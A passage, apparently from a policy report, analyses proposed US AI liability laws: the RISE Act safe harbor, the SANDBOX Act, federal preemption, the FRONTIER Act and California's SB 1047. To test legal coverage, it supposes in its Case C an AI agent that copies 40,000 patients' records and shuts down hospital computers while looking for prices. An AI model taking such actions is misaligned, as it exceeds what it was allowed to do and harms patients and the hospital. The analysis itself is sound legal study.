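| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Anyone who exploits personal data without consent, or aids and abets it | Individuals | Largest of actual loss, triple profits or $1,000; punitive damages possible | Referred to Senate committee |
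| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images; platforms that fail to remove them | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | Restitution after a conviction | Became law |
| DEFIANCE Act | People who make, share or solicit sexual deepfakes | Victims | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual losses and profits; punitive damages possible | Passed Senate; no House vote |
| GUARD Act | Companies that offer chatbots to the public | US and state attorneys general | Restitution if the US Attorney General obtains it | Approved by Senate committee; no floor vote |

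The best argument for narrow claims is that they make the law's requirements clearer to companies and courts. A platform can easily tell whether 48 hours have passed since a request, whereas a developer has to guess whether a jury several years later will find its safeguards reasonable. Fixed damages also spare victims the expense of proving how much a humiliation harmed them. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, praises the bill's specificity for protecting online speech from censorship.

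This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Under the GUARD Act, courts would still have to decide whether an age check was reasonable and whether a chatbot simulated a "sustained interpersonal relationship". The data bill's consent test is simple, but it would apply to almost every use of personal information.

Narrow bills also look easier to pass, though who would have to pay may matter more than how limited the subject is. Of the four, one became law, one passed the Senate without objection and one cleared its committee unanimously, while the AI LEAD Act never left committee. The data bill has not moved either, although it covers only one kind of conduct. It would expose nearly every developer of a large language model to damages, whereas the two image measures mostly target individuals and platforms.

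### Why Cases B and C remain uncovered

None of the four measures would compensate the people injured in Case B for the attack. The man did not need their data or images to build the weapon. The GUARD Act's original offense included encouraging imminent violence against anyone, but solving a technical problem for a man who has already decided to attack is not clearly encouragement. The substitute would not apply because it concerns chatbots that push minors toward violence or self-harm.

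In Case C, the data bill might produce a large award, but only for the copying of patient records. Suppose the agent copied the records of 40,000 patients while looking for prices. At $1,000 each, the patients could claim $40 million if a court decided that the supplier or the developer was the "person" who took the data. Under the bill, the hospital could recover nothing for its computers, and a patient whose emergency treatment came too late could not recover for that injury, because it was caused by the outage rather than the copying. If the agent had shut down the same computers without touching any records, nobody would have a claim under the bill.

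Supporters of narrow laws can answer that Congress could fill each gap with another bill. The Hawley–Murphy proposal on hacking would do this for much of Case C. But Congress usually acts after a harm has become common. Sexual deepfakes began to spread online in late 2017, more than seven years before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A similar delay would do far more damage if the harm were a biological attack.

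Case B is also difficult to cover with a narrow claim, even if Congress acts early. A law can describe the act of publishing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent and attach a penalty, because the act is wrong in itself. But answering questions about biology is usually lawful and useful, so a court would still have to judge the model's safeguards, which narrow liability is meant to avoid.

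## Safe harbors: the RISE Act's conditional protection from lawsuits

Hawley, Blumenthal and Durbin wanted to give people more ways to sue AI companies. In June 2025 Senator Lummis proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they published details of how their systems work. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would apply to mistakes an AI tool makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it for a client. It would not protect the companies in Cases A, B and C, because none of those cases involves such a professional.

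### How a safe harbor differs from other protections

A safe harbor protects defendants that meet stated conditions. An ordinary immunity, such as Section 230, depends on the kind of defendant or claim, so the defendant does not have to take any steps to qualify. A compliance defense is weaker than either, since following the rules is only evidence that the defendant was careful. A damages cap leaves the defendant liable but limits what it pays.

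Suppose a careless developer causes an injury worth $3 million, after publishing everything that a disclosure law required.

| Protection | Developer pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | It would owe nothing even if it had published nothing |
| Safe harbor for disclosure | $0 | It met the condition |
| Compliance defense | $0 or $3 million | The jury decides whether following the rules was careful enough |
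| Damages cap of $1 million | $1 million | The cap limits the award |

If a developer fails to meet a condition of a safe harbor, the claimant still has to prove under ordinary law that the developer is liable.

Congress could also choose a weaker safe harbor. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbor for harm that users cause by misusing frontier models. Its preferred version gives developers full protection, but it also offers two weaker alternatives. Lawmakers could withdraw the protection for very large harms, such as property damage of $500 million or more, or they could create a rebuttable presumption that a claimant could overcome with evidence. The RISE Act does neither, so a protected developer owes nothing for ordinary carelessness, however large the harm.

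### Which developers and professionals the bill covers

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines a developer as anyone who creates, trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or sells it under their own brand, with no minimum size or computing threshold. Both the company that trained a model and a software vendor that puts its own name on that model can qualify.

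A "learned professional" must have specialized training, a government license or other authorization, and a duty of care to clients. The definition also requires that the person "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. If a doctor approves an AI tool's reading of a scan without looking at the scan, the patient could argue that the doctor was not exercising independent judgment and that the developer therefore has no protection. The developer would reply that the phrase describes how doctors are expected to work, not what this doctor did in one case.

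The bill also protects developers from lawsuits by people who are not clients. If an engineer uses an AI tool to design a footbridge for a city and the tool miscalculates the load, a pedestrian injured in the collapse could not sue the developer. The protection applies even though she never hired the engineer, because the error happened while he was working for a client.

The protection applies to "errors", which include false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm. It would therefore protect developers from lawsuits over foreseeable mistakes, the usual subject of a negligence claim.

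### What a developer must publish

Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything), any guiding document used in training, and the instructions for people who rate the model's answers. The developer can redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

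The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

No agency would check these documents, and the bill sets no minimum accuracy. A tool that missed a third of tumors could qualify if its developer disclosed that. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a thin one might be enough if competitors also publish little.

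A vendor that builds on another company's model may be unable to meet the Act's conditions, because it cannot publish training instructions that the other company keeps secret. VentureBeat (2025) expected that engineers would have to confirm that every upstream supplier had published its documents.

Developers have 30 days to update the documents after they deploy a new version or discover a "new and material failure mode". A developer that misses this deadline loses its protection only if the missed update proximately causes a harm after the deadline. VentureBeat reported, incorrectly, that missing the deadline is enough to lose it. A claimant could argue that an outdated model card also breaks the basic duty to maintain it "continuously", which has no causation requirement. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the 30-day rule pointless.

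The bill does not protect recklessness or willful misconduct. State claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use also survive. Otherwise, a protected developer would be immune from any state claim over an error, including a claim that a defective design caused it. PYMNTS, a payments news site, instead described the bill as displacing state rules on liability for the use of AI systems, not their design. The text does not settle whether "civil liability" includes civil penalties that a state attorney general seeks.

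### A doctor relies on a misread scan

A radiologist uses an AI tool to check a chest scan. The tool reports no tumor, and she agrees. Another doctor finds the cancer nine months later, and the delay has caused the patient $3 million of harm.

Under ordinary tort law, the patient can sue the radiologist for malpractice. *Navigating the new frontier*, a review of AI in stroke care, explains that the radiologist's care is measured against the skill and judgment of a competent physician in similar circumstances. The patient can also sue the developer for negligence or a defective product. If the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the radiologist and 60% to the developer, the radiologist pays $1.2 million and the developer pays $1.8 million.

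Under the RISE Act, a developer that met the conditions pays nothing. State law determines how much the radiologist pays. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, and the jury can assign a share to an immune company, she pays $1.2 million and the patient does not receive the other $1.8 million. In a state where she owes the whole loss, she pays $3 million and probably could not recover any of it from the developer. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, lets a deployer that pays in the developer's place seek reimbursement.

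The patient does worst if a competent radiologist would also have missed the tumor. The radiologist was not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient receives nothing even if the tool was defective.

Suppose the tool often misses tumors behind the heart. If the developer knew this before release and left it out of the documentation, it never qualified for protection. If it discovered the problem on March 1, it has until March 31 to update the documentation. It would normally keep its protection for a scan on March 20, unless its failure to disclose the problem by then was reckless. For a scan on April 15, it loses its protection if the patient proves that the missing update caused the harm. The patient could find this impossible to prove if the radiologist admits that she never reads the documentation, because she would have acted the same way with an update.

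| Situation | Radiologist pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law, both at fault | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | $3 million |
| RISE Act, both at fault, separate shares | $1.2 million | $0 | $1.2 million |
| RISE Act, both at fault, radiologist owes the whole loss | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |
| RISE Act, only the tool at fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| RISE Act protection lost over an unpublished failure, both at fault | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | $3 million |

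### Can professionals judge the tool?

Lummis's case for the bill depends on the premises that professionals can judge a tool once its developer has disclosed how it works, that disclosure makes tools safer, and that legal certainty encourages their use. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would keep their duty to verify a system's output and "stand behind the advice they deliver".

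Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, casts doubt on the premise about professional judgment. *Clinical significance, challenges and limitations in using artificial intelligence for electrocardiography-based diagnosis*, a review of AI tools that read heart recordings, warns that inexperienced clinicians may trust such tools blindly. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, which discusses brain cancer care in the European Union, argues that the opacity of AI makes it nearly impossible to understand its results and recognize errors in them.

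A radiologist can check a tool's reading of a scan by looking at the image herself, just as a lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites. But she has nothing comparable to check if a tool predicts a patient's risk of a stroke over the next five years. Checking also takes sustained attention. If a tool is right about 99 scans in 100 and she reads 50 a day, she will see a wrong answer about once every two days. She can learn the error rate from the model card, but not which scan the tool has misread.

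### Does disclosure make tools safer?

Publication would let hospitals compare tools and let outside researchers look for dangerous instructions. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat. Its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, was concerned that a company could accept the risk of lawsuits and keep its specification secret, that 30 days could be too long to wait in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. The first problem is the most serious, because developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to keep their specifications secret.

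Documentation can also improve safety without a safe harbor. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) urges frontier AI companies to document their risk management more fully, partly to reduce their liability for any harm. Courts could then compare a company's conduct with other developers' practices. Under the RISE Act, by contrast, a developer that published an honest account of a flaw could use that account to block a lawsuit, even though it would otherwise have been evidence in the case.

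This weakens the incentive to fix known defects. Suppose a flaw causes five missed tumors a year, at $3 million each, and the developer would normally owe 60% of the damages, or $9 million. A $4 million fix would be worthwhile. Under the RISE Act, the developer could describe the flaw in its documentation, leave it unfixed and owe nothing. A patient could call that reckless, but the developer would answer that it had warned every doctor. Hospitals might switch to a better tool, especially since their doctors remain liable, but they couldn't if every tool on the market had the same flaw.

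### Would certainty encourage use?

Lummis's office argued that differing state liability standards discourage investment in AI for professionals. The bill would reduce developers' uncertainty about liability, though they might have to go to court to learn whether a model card was rigorous enough.

The RISE Act would do less for the doctors who decide whether to use AI tools. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, an Italian discussion of medical liability, argues that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to follow standard care and sometimes reject AI recommendations, which harms some patients. The Act leaves doctors' liability in place. In states where a doctor can owe the whole loss, it would increase her risk by removing the developer as a source of payment.

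That fear may be exaggerated. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports an experiment with 2,000 US adults, who were less inclined to hold a doctor liable if the doctor had accepted the AI's advice. Their answers may not predict what a jury would do after hearing expert witnesses. But if juries reason the same way, doctors have a legal reason to defer to the AI, which conflicts with the independent judgment the bill relies on.

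Doctors also want clear rules, but not necessarily those in the RISE Act. A physician interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* proposed that the company behind an AI system share responsibility for its results. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* proposes an approach to AI misdiagnosis that would leave developers with more responsibility than the RISE Act does. A developer would have to meet eight standards before deployment, including technical safeguards and disclosure. In return, courts would presume that the product was not defective, but a patient could still prove otherwise. This is better for patients because a developer could not protect itself simply by describing a defect.

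### The bill in 2026

The RISE Act attracted little support in Congress. The American Institute of Physics page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* shows no companion bill in the House. Policy Soup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as currently in the Senate Commerce Committee.

The RISE Act would need at least one change before passage, to its effective date of December 1, 2025. If Congress passed the bill unchanged in 2027, the law could eliminate claims over injuries that had already happened.

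Other proposals in 2026 moved away from protecting developers against lawsuits. The draft Trump America AI Act would preserve common-law claims, which the law firm Baker Donelson considered important for health care companies. In October the White House favored lawsuits over new rules, Stanciuc reported. A White House task force later urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the AI software company Emergent. This would also reward disclosure, but with leniency from regulators rather than protection from lawsuits by injured people.

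### The SANDBOX Act waives regulations, not lawsuits

Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would offer a different kind of protection. Companies could apply to have federal regulations waived or modified while they tested AI products, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reports that applicants would have to describe the safety and financial risks and how they would reduce them. Each waiver would last two years.

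Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that extensions could let a waiver last ten years in total and that a company would get its waiver automatically if the agency did not act within 90 days. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could also overrule an agency that refused a waiver. Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025, and AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) lists it as proposed but not enacted.

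Lawfare pointed out that the program could not waive federal statutes, cancel state laws or change private rights of action. If the developer of the scan-reading tool obtained a waiver from a Food and Drug Administration testing rule, the patient could still sue, but the waiver could weaken her case because she could no longer cite a violation of that rule as evidence of negligence. The RISE Act would instead leave the testing rule in force and protect the developer from her lawsuit.

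## Preemption: when federal law overrides state AI liability

The SANDBOX Act would leave state laws in place. From 2025 onward, other proposals in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws, and President Trump tried to discourage those laws by executive order. Most people injured by an AI system would sue under state tort law, so a key question is whether a ban on state "AI laws" would also end ordinary lawsuits over negligence and defective products.

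### Express, conflict and field preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, state law gives way to valid federal law. This can happen in three ways:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not make or enforce certain laws. If a federal act barred state rules on how companies train AI models, a state could not require developers to remove weapons research from their training data.
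- Conflict preemption: State law gives way if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill provides for classified tests. A state law that made developers publish the classified results would conflict with it.
- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. If Congress created a detailed licensing system for frontier models, a court might decide that no state could require a license of its own.

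Only express preemption needs a clause in the statute. Courts can infer the others from what the federal law does.

### Would a ban on AI laws stop a negligence suit?

Whether a federal law preempting state AI laws would also block negligence suits depends on how Congress words it. Few people would call negligence law an AI law, because it applies to everyone and comes largely from judges. But a $10 million jury verdict against a developer for a careless design puts pressure on the developer to change the design, much as a statute would.

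In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat propeller killed his wife. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set boat safety standards different from the federal ones. The Supreme Court let him sue, reasoning that these words suggest rules enacted by a legislature or agency. The statute also expressly preserved liability under common law, which is made by judges. The medical device statute in *Riegel* barred state "requirements" that differed from federal ones, and the Court held that this word includes duties under tort law. A federal ban on state AI "laws or regulations" would therefore probably let the hospital in Case C sue, but a ban on state "requirements" might not.

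Congress can remove most of the doubt with a savings clause, which states that an act leaves certain state law in place, but conflict preemption can still apply. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Court rejected her claim, despite a savings clause for common law, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. A developer in Case B could use Honda's defense if regulators had let companies choose among several safeguards and the families claimed that the developer should have used a particular one.

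Even field preemption may leave tort suits in place. The federal government controls nuclear safety, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Court held that this did not bar a $10 million punitive award against a plutonium plant. Congress had given radiation victims no federal remedy, and the Court doubted that it would have taken away their state remedies without saying so. Victims of an AI system could make the same argument about any federal safety law that gave them no right to sue.

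### What "conflicts" means in the AI LEAD Act

Section 304 of the U.S. Senate text displaces state law "only where State law conflicts" with the Act, and it lets states adopt stronger protections. It does not define a conflict. The missing definition causes little difficulty when a state is stricter than Congress, but it matters more when a state limits what injured people can recover, as some do.

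Suppose a jury in Case A finds that the boy has $2 million in medical costs and $3 million in pain and suffering, and his state caps damages for pain and suffering at $500,000. Under state law he would receive $2.5 million. Under the federal claim he should receive $5 million, because the Act sets no cap. The developer could argue that the Act also doesn't explain how to calculate damages, so the court should borrow the state's cap. Courts sometimes fill gaps in federal statutes with state law, but they are reluctant to borrow a rule that undercuts the federal claim.

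The cap would probably still apply to his state claim. A developer can obey both laws, and the boy can avoid the cap by using the federal claim. He could bring both claims together but could not collect twice for the same injury.

The state in Case A might shield developers completely if they publish a model card, as the RISE Act would do nationally for some claims. *Martinez v. California* (1980) suggests that this shield would end the family's state claim but leave the federal one. In *Martinez*, the family of a 15-year-old girl murdered by a parolee sued the officials who had released him. The Supreme Court let a California immunity law block the family's state claim but said that it could not block their federal civil rights claim, which failed for a different reason.

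The family could argue that the Act preempts the entire shield because the shield obstructs the Act's purpose. That argument is weak because section 304 protects stronger state laws but does not prohibit weaker ones.

Other parts of the Act conflict more clearly with state law. Section 201 makes certain waivers unenforceable even if they concern liability under "applicable State law", so it would override a state rule that upheld them. Section 101(b)(4) provides that a product can be defective even if it complies with safety rules. A state therefore could not make compliance a complete defense to the federal claim, though it could do so for claims under its own law.

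The developer might also argue that a strict state law conflicts with the balance Congress chose, as the driver's claim did in *Geier*. Section 304(b) is a good answer, since it preserves stronger protections that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". But preserving them means the Act would not produce uniform law, despite the "more predictable legal outcomes" promised in its findings. A developer would still face 50 sets of state rules, plus a federal claim. Congress could at least settle the disputes about weaker state laws by stating that no state cap or immunity applies to a claim under the Act.

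### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an opponents' memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, reprints a version of the moratorium that covered "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

The words "law or regulation" resemble those in *Sprietsma*, and that resemblance would have helped injured people. But the exception for generally applicable law listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could impose only under certain conditions, which suggests that the ban would otherwise have covered lawsuits. A requirement under a generally applicable law was exempt if it treated AI the same as other systems that "provide comparable functions".

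The memo argues that this exception would have saved nothing from preemption, because AI usually replaces a person rather than another machine. The problem is serious in Case A, since no ordinary product does what a companion chatbot does. It is less serious for an AI system that runs an elevator, which a court could compare with an older mechanical controller.

The memo's version had another drafting fault. It joined the exception's four conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them, including that its "primary purpose and effect" be to remove legal obstacles to AI or help deploy it. Negligence law has no such purpose, so the exception, read literally, could never have applied to it. A court might have rejected that reading, though, because it would have made the words on generally applicable law almost useless.

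The memo goes too far in warning that automated cars could have ignored speed limits, because those limits apply to every car and do not regulate AI as such. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reads the moratorium more narrowly, as a ban on state AI laws that were not generally applicable. He agrees with the memo that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. The memo also quotes a letter in which 40 state attorneys general make the same objection.

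On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal after an attempt at a compromise collapsed.

Republicans tried again that fall, and in November they were circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in opposition, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), and the final defense bill left preemption out.

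### What the executive order could and could not do

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which the order described as "cumbersome", "onerous" and "excessive", according to National Law Review. The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also called for proposed legislation to preempt state laws.

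An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot repeal a state law or stop a state court from hearing a case, so the family in Case A could have sued the day after Trump signed the order exactly as they could the day before. The order's practical effect depended on powers the government already had:

- Lawsuits: The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal ground. One possible argument is that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made that harder to win, because the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of certain pork even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states.
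- Funding: An agency can attach conditions to a grant only if Congress has authorized them.
- Regulations: A federal regulation can override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The claim is right about presidents but slightly too broad about agencies, since a valid federal regulation can preempt state law. However, Congress has given no agency general authority over AI, which leaves little room for such regulations.

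The order could still discourage a state that wanted to avoid a lawsuit or feared losing money. But six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that combined preemption with new federal duties. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits.

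Unlike the moratorium, the draft has a savings clause. According to McGuireWoods, the draft would not "abridge or alter" state common-law remedies. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that these remedies include product liability claims. The families in Case B could therefore sue the developer for negligence.

The families might not be able to sue the auditor, however. Under the draft, federally licensed organizations would check whether a developer's safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office states that they would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. If an auditor carelessly approved the model in Case B, the families could recover only from the developer, which might be unable to pay them all.

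The savings clause also treats court decisions and statutes differently. If a state's highest court adopted strict liability for AI developers, the clause would protect that rule as common law. If the legislature passed the same rule, a developer could argue that it specifically regulates model development, and the state would respond that it regulates harm after deployment.

Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in a forbidden way. By the same reasoning, a law aimed at chatbot operators might be invalid if operators could realistically comply only by retraining the model. Bullock is unsure whether many state laws on chatbots and children would survive. A rule against encouraging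 self-harm would have a good chance if an operator could comply by adding a filter to the finished product.

The draft's effect on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois is also uncertain. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" all three, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt them. But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive. The draft's wording supports the view that all three would be preempted, at least for duties that apply before a model is deployed.

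### Is the FRONTIER Act its successor?

Obernolte, Trahan and the four members who had joined them in releasing the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees that day. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill keeps the draft's rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models, but not its provisions on education and the workforce.

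The preemption clause is now narrower, but it no longer has a three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only three subjects, all related to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who must audit or verify their safety work, and which incidents they must report. States could otherwise regulate AI development, and the bill expressly preserves their laws protecting minors from AI.

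The clause that preserved common-law remedies is gone too. States could not enforce any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. The lawsuit in *Riegel* failed because of the word "requirement", and a developer could use the same word against a claim for inadequate warnings. In Case B, the families might argue that the developer should have warned the public about what its model could do. The developer could reply that such a duty is a state rule on disclosing catastrophic risks.

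The families have two good answers. The bill preserves "generally applicable" requirements that do not target AI developers, a description that fits negligence law well, and the duty to give reasonable warnings is not new. Their claim that the model should have had better safeguards is even less vulnerable to preemption, because it does not concern disclosure, audits or reports. Most tort suits would therefore survive, but the sponsors could avoid the argument by restoring the missing clause.

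The word "new" is also ambiguous. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but California could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acts are not new. Deleting the word would remove the ambiguity.

Smaller models could fall into a gap between federal and state law. The bill's duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations, while section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model. Suppose a company trains a small model that is unusually good at designing viruses. The bill would not make the company report incidents, and the company could argue that section 9 also prevents states from doing so. A state could answer that the bill defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of frontier models, so section 9 doesn't cover smaller ones.

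Another 2026 proposal, the draft Trump America AI Act, also separated safety regulation from lawsuits. It would have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but preserved common law, according to National Law Review. The Senate's duty-of-care draft, also from 2026, would have overridden state AI laws too, as Stan reported, but its effect on tort claims was unclear.

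| Measure | State law it would displace | How long | Negligence suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Laws that conflict with the Act | Permanently | Preserved; the Act adds a federal claim |
| House moratorium, version in the memo | Laws regulating AI | Ten years | Uncertain |
| December 2025 executive order | None by itself | Not applicable | Unaffected |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Expressly preserved |
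| FRONTIER Act | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Permanently | Probably preserved as generally applicable law |
| Trump America AI Act draft | Laws on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk; most digital-replica laws | Not specified in the summaries | Expressly preserved |

### The case for one national rule

A company usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect decide how the model is built for the whole country. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned against letting "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" put the US behind China (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In a model statute, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, adds that conflicting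 rules fragment safety practices and are especially hard on startups and open-source developers.

The burden of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit, a developer would pay $20 million, but it would pay only $2 million if they all accepted the same audit. Bullock describes the transparency rules in the three state frontier AI laws as substantially identical, which weakens the patchwork argument for preempting those rules.

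He thinks the federal government's greater capacity is a better reason for a national law. The Commerce Department can write detailed rules and license auditors, whereas the Illinois law does not expressly authorize any agency to define a proper audit. Auditors that depend on AI companies for their fees have a reason to be lenient, and a state with few technical experts may not notice that leniency.

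These arguments for uniform regulation apply less well to lawsuits. Ball's statute and the June draft both preserve common law, which already differs from state to state. A single national liability standard would require Congress to replace state tort claims with a federal claim, and neither proposal would do that.

### The case against displacing states first

Opponents object that Congress would remove state protections before showing that it could provide its own. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* argued that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful rules. The objection is strongest against the moratorium, which offered no federal protections in return. The June draft did create federal duties, mainly on transparency and catastrophic risk, but no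 duty of care that an injured person could enforce.

ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) criticized the line between development and deployment. Developers control the training data and safety techniques, so they are often the only ones who can fix a dangerous model. A state limited to regulating deployers could order the app company in Case A to add a filter or close the app, but it could not make the developer correct the underlying model.

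Preemption can also weaken the lawsuits it still allows, because victims can no longer rely on a breach of the state's safety rule. If Congress displaced a state's rule on testing AI agents, the hospital in Case C could still sue, but it would have to persuade a jury that a careful developer would have run the test. A federal testing rule could serve the same purpose as the state's if courts let victims rely on it.

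Bullock was most concerned about laws states had not yet written. He expected AI risks to become harder to deny, and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. The three-year ban would have covered most of that period. He considered the draft's safety provisions the best yet proposed, but concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good. He would have accepted preemption limited to state laws that Congress replaced with equivalent federal ones.

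The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, comes much closer to that trade. Its permanent preemption makes the quality of the federal rules more important, because states could not step in if the Commerce Department enforced them poorly. State attorneys general could seek fines under the federal rules, but state legislatures could not pass stronger ones on the same subjects.

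## State frontier AI laws compared with the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to displace parts of three state laws, from California, New York and Illinois. These laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents, and they impose fines on developers that don't. They give people injured by AI no new right to sue, so they do little of what the AI LEAD Act would do, though the plans could become useful evidence in a negligence suit against a developer. California's legislature had earlier passed a bill that would have required reasonable care, but the governor vetoed it.

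### California's vetoed duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. A company that adapted such a model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, costing more than $10 million.

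The bill's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or harm of similar gravity. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

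Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and misuse, and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

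A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been conclusive, so a developer that perfectly followed a poor protocol could still have been liable. Departing from the protocol would have been a separate violation, because developers had to implement their protocols as written.

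The bill would have allowed the attorney general to sue and seek damages, including punitive damages. It created no new claims for injured people but preserved their existing ones. Penalties would have gone to a state enforcement fund, but the bill did not specify whose losses the damages would cover or whether victims would receive them.

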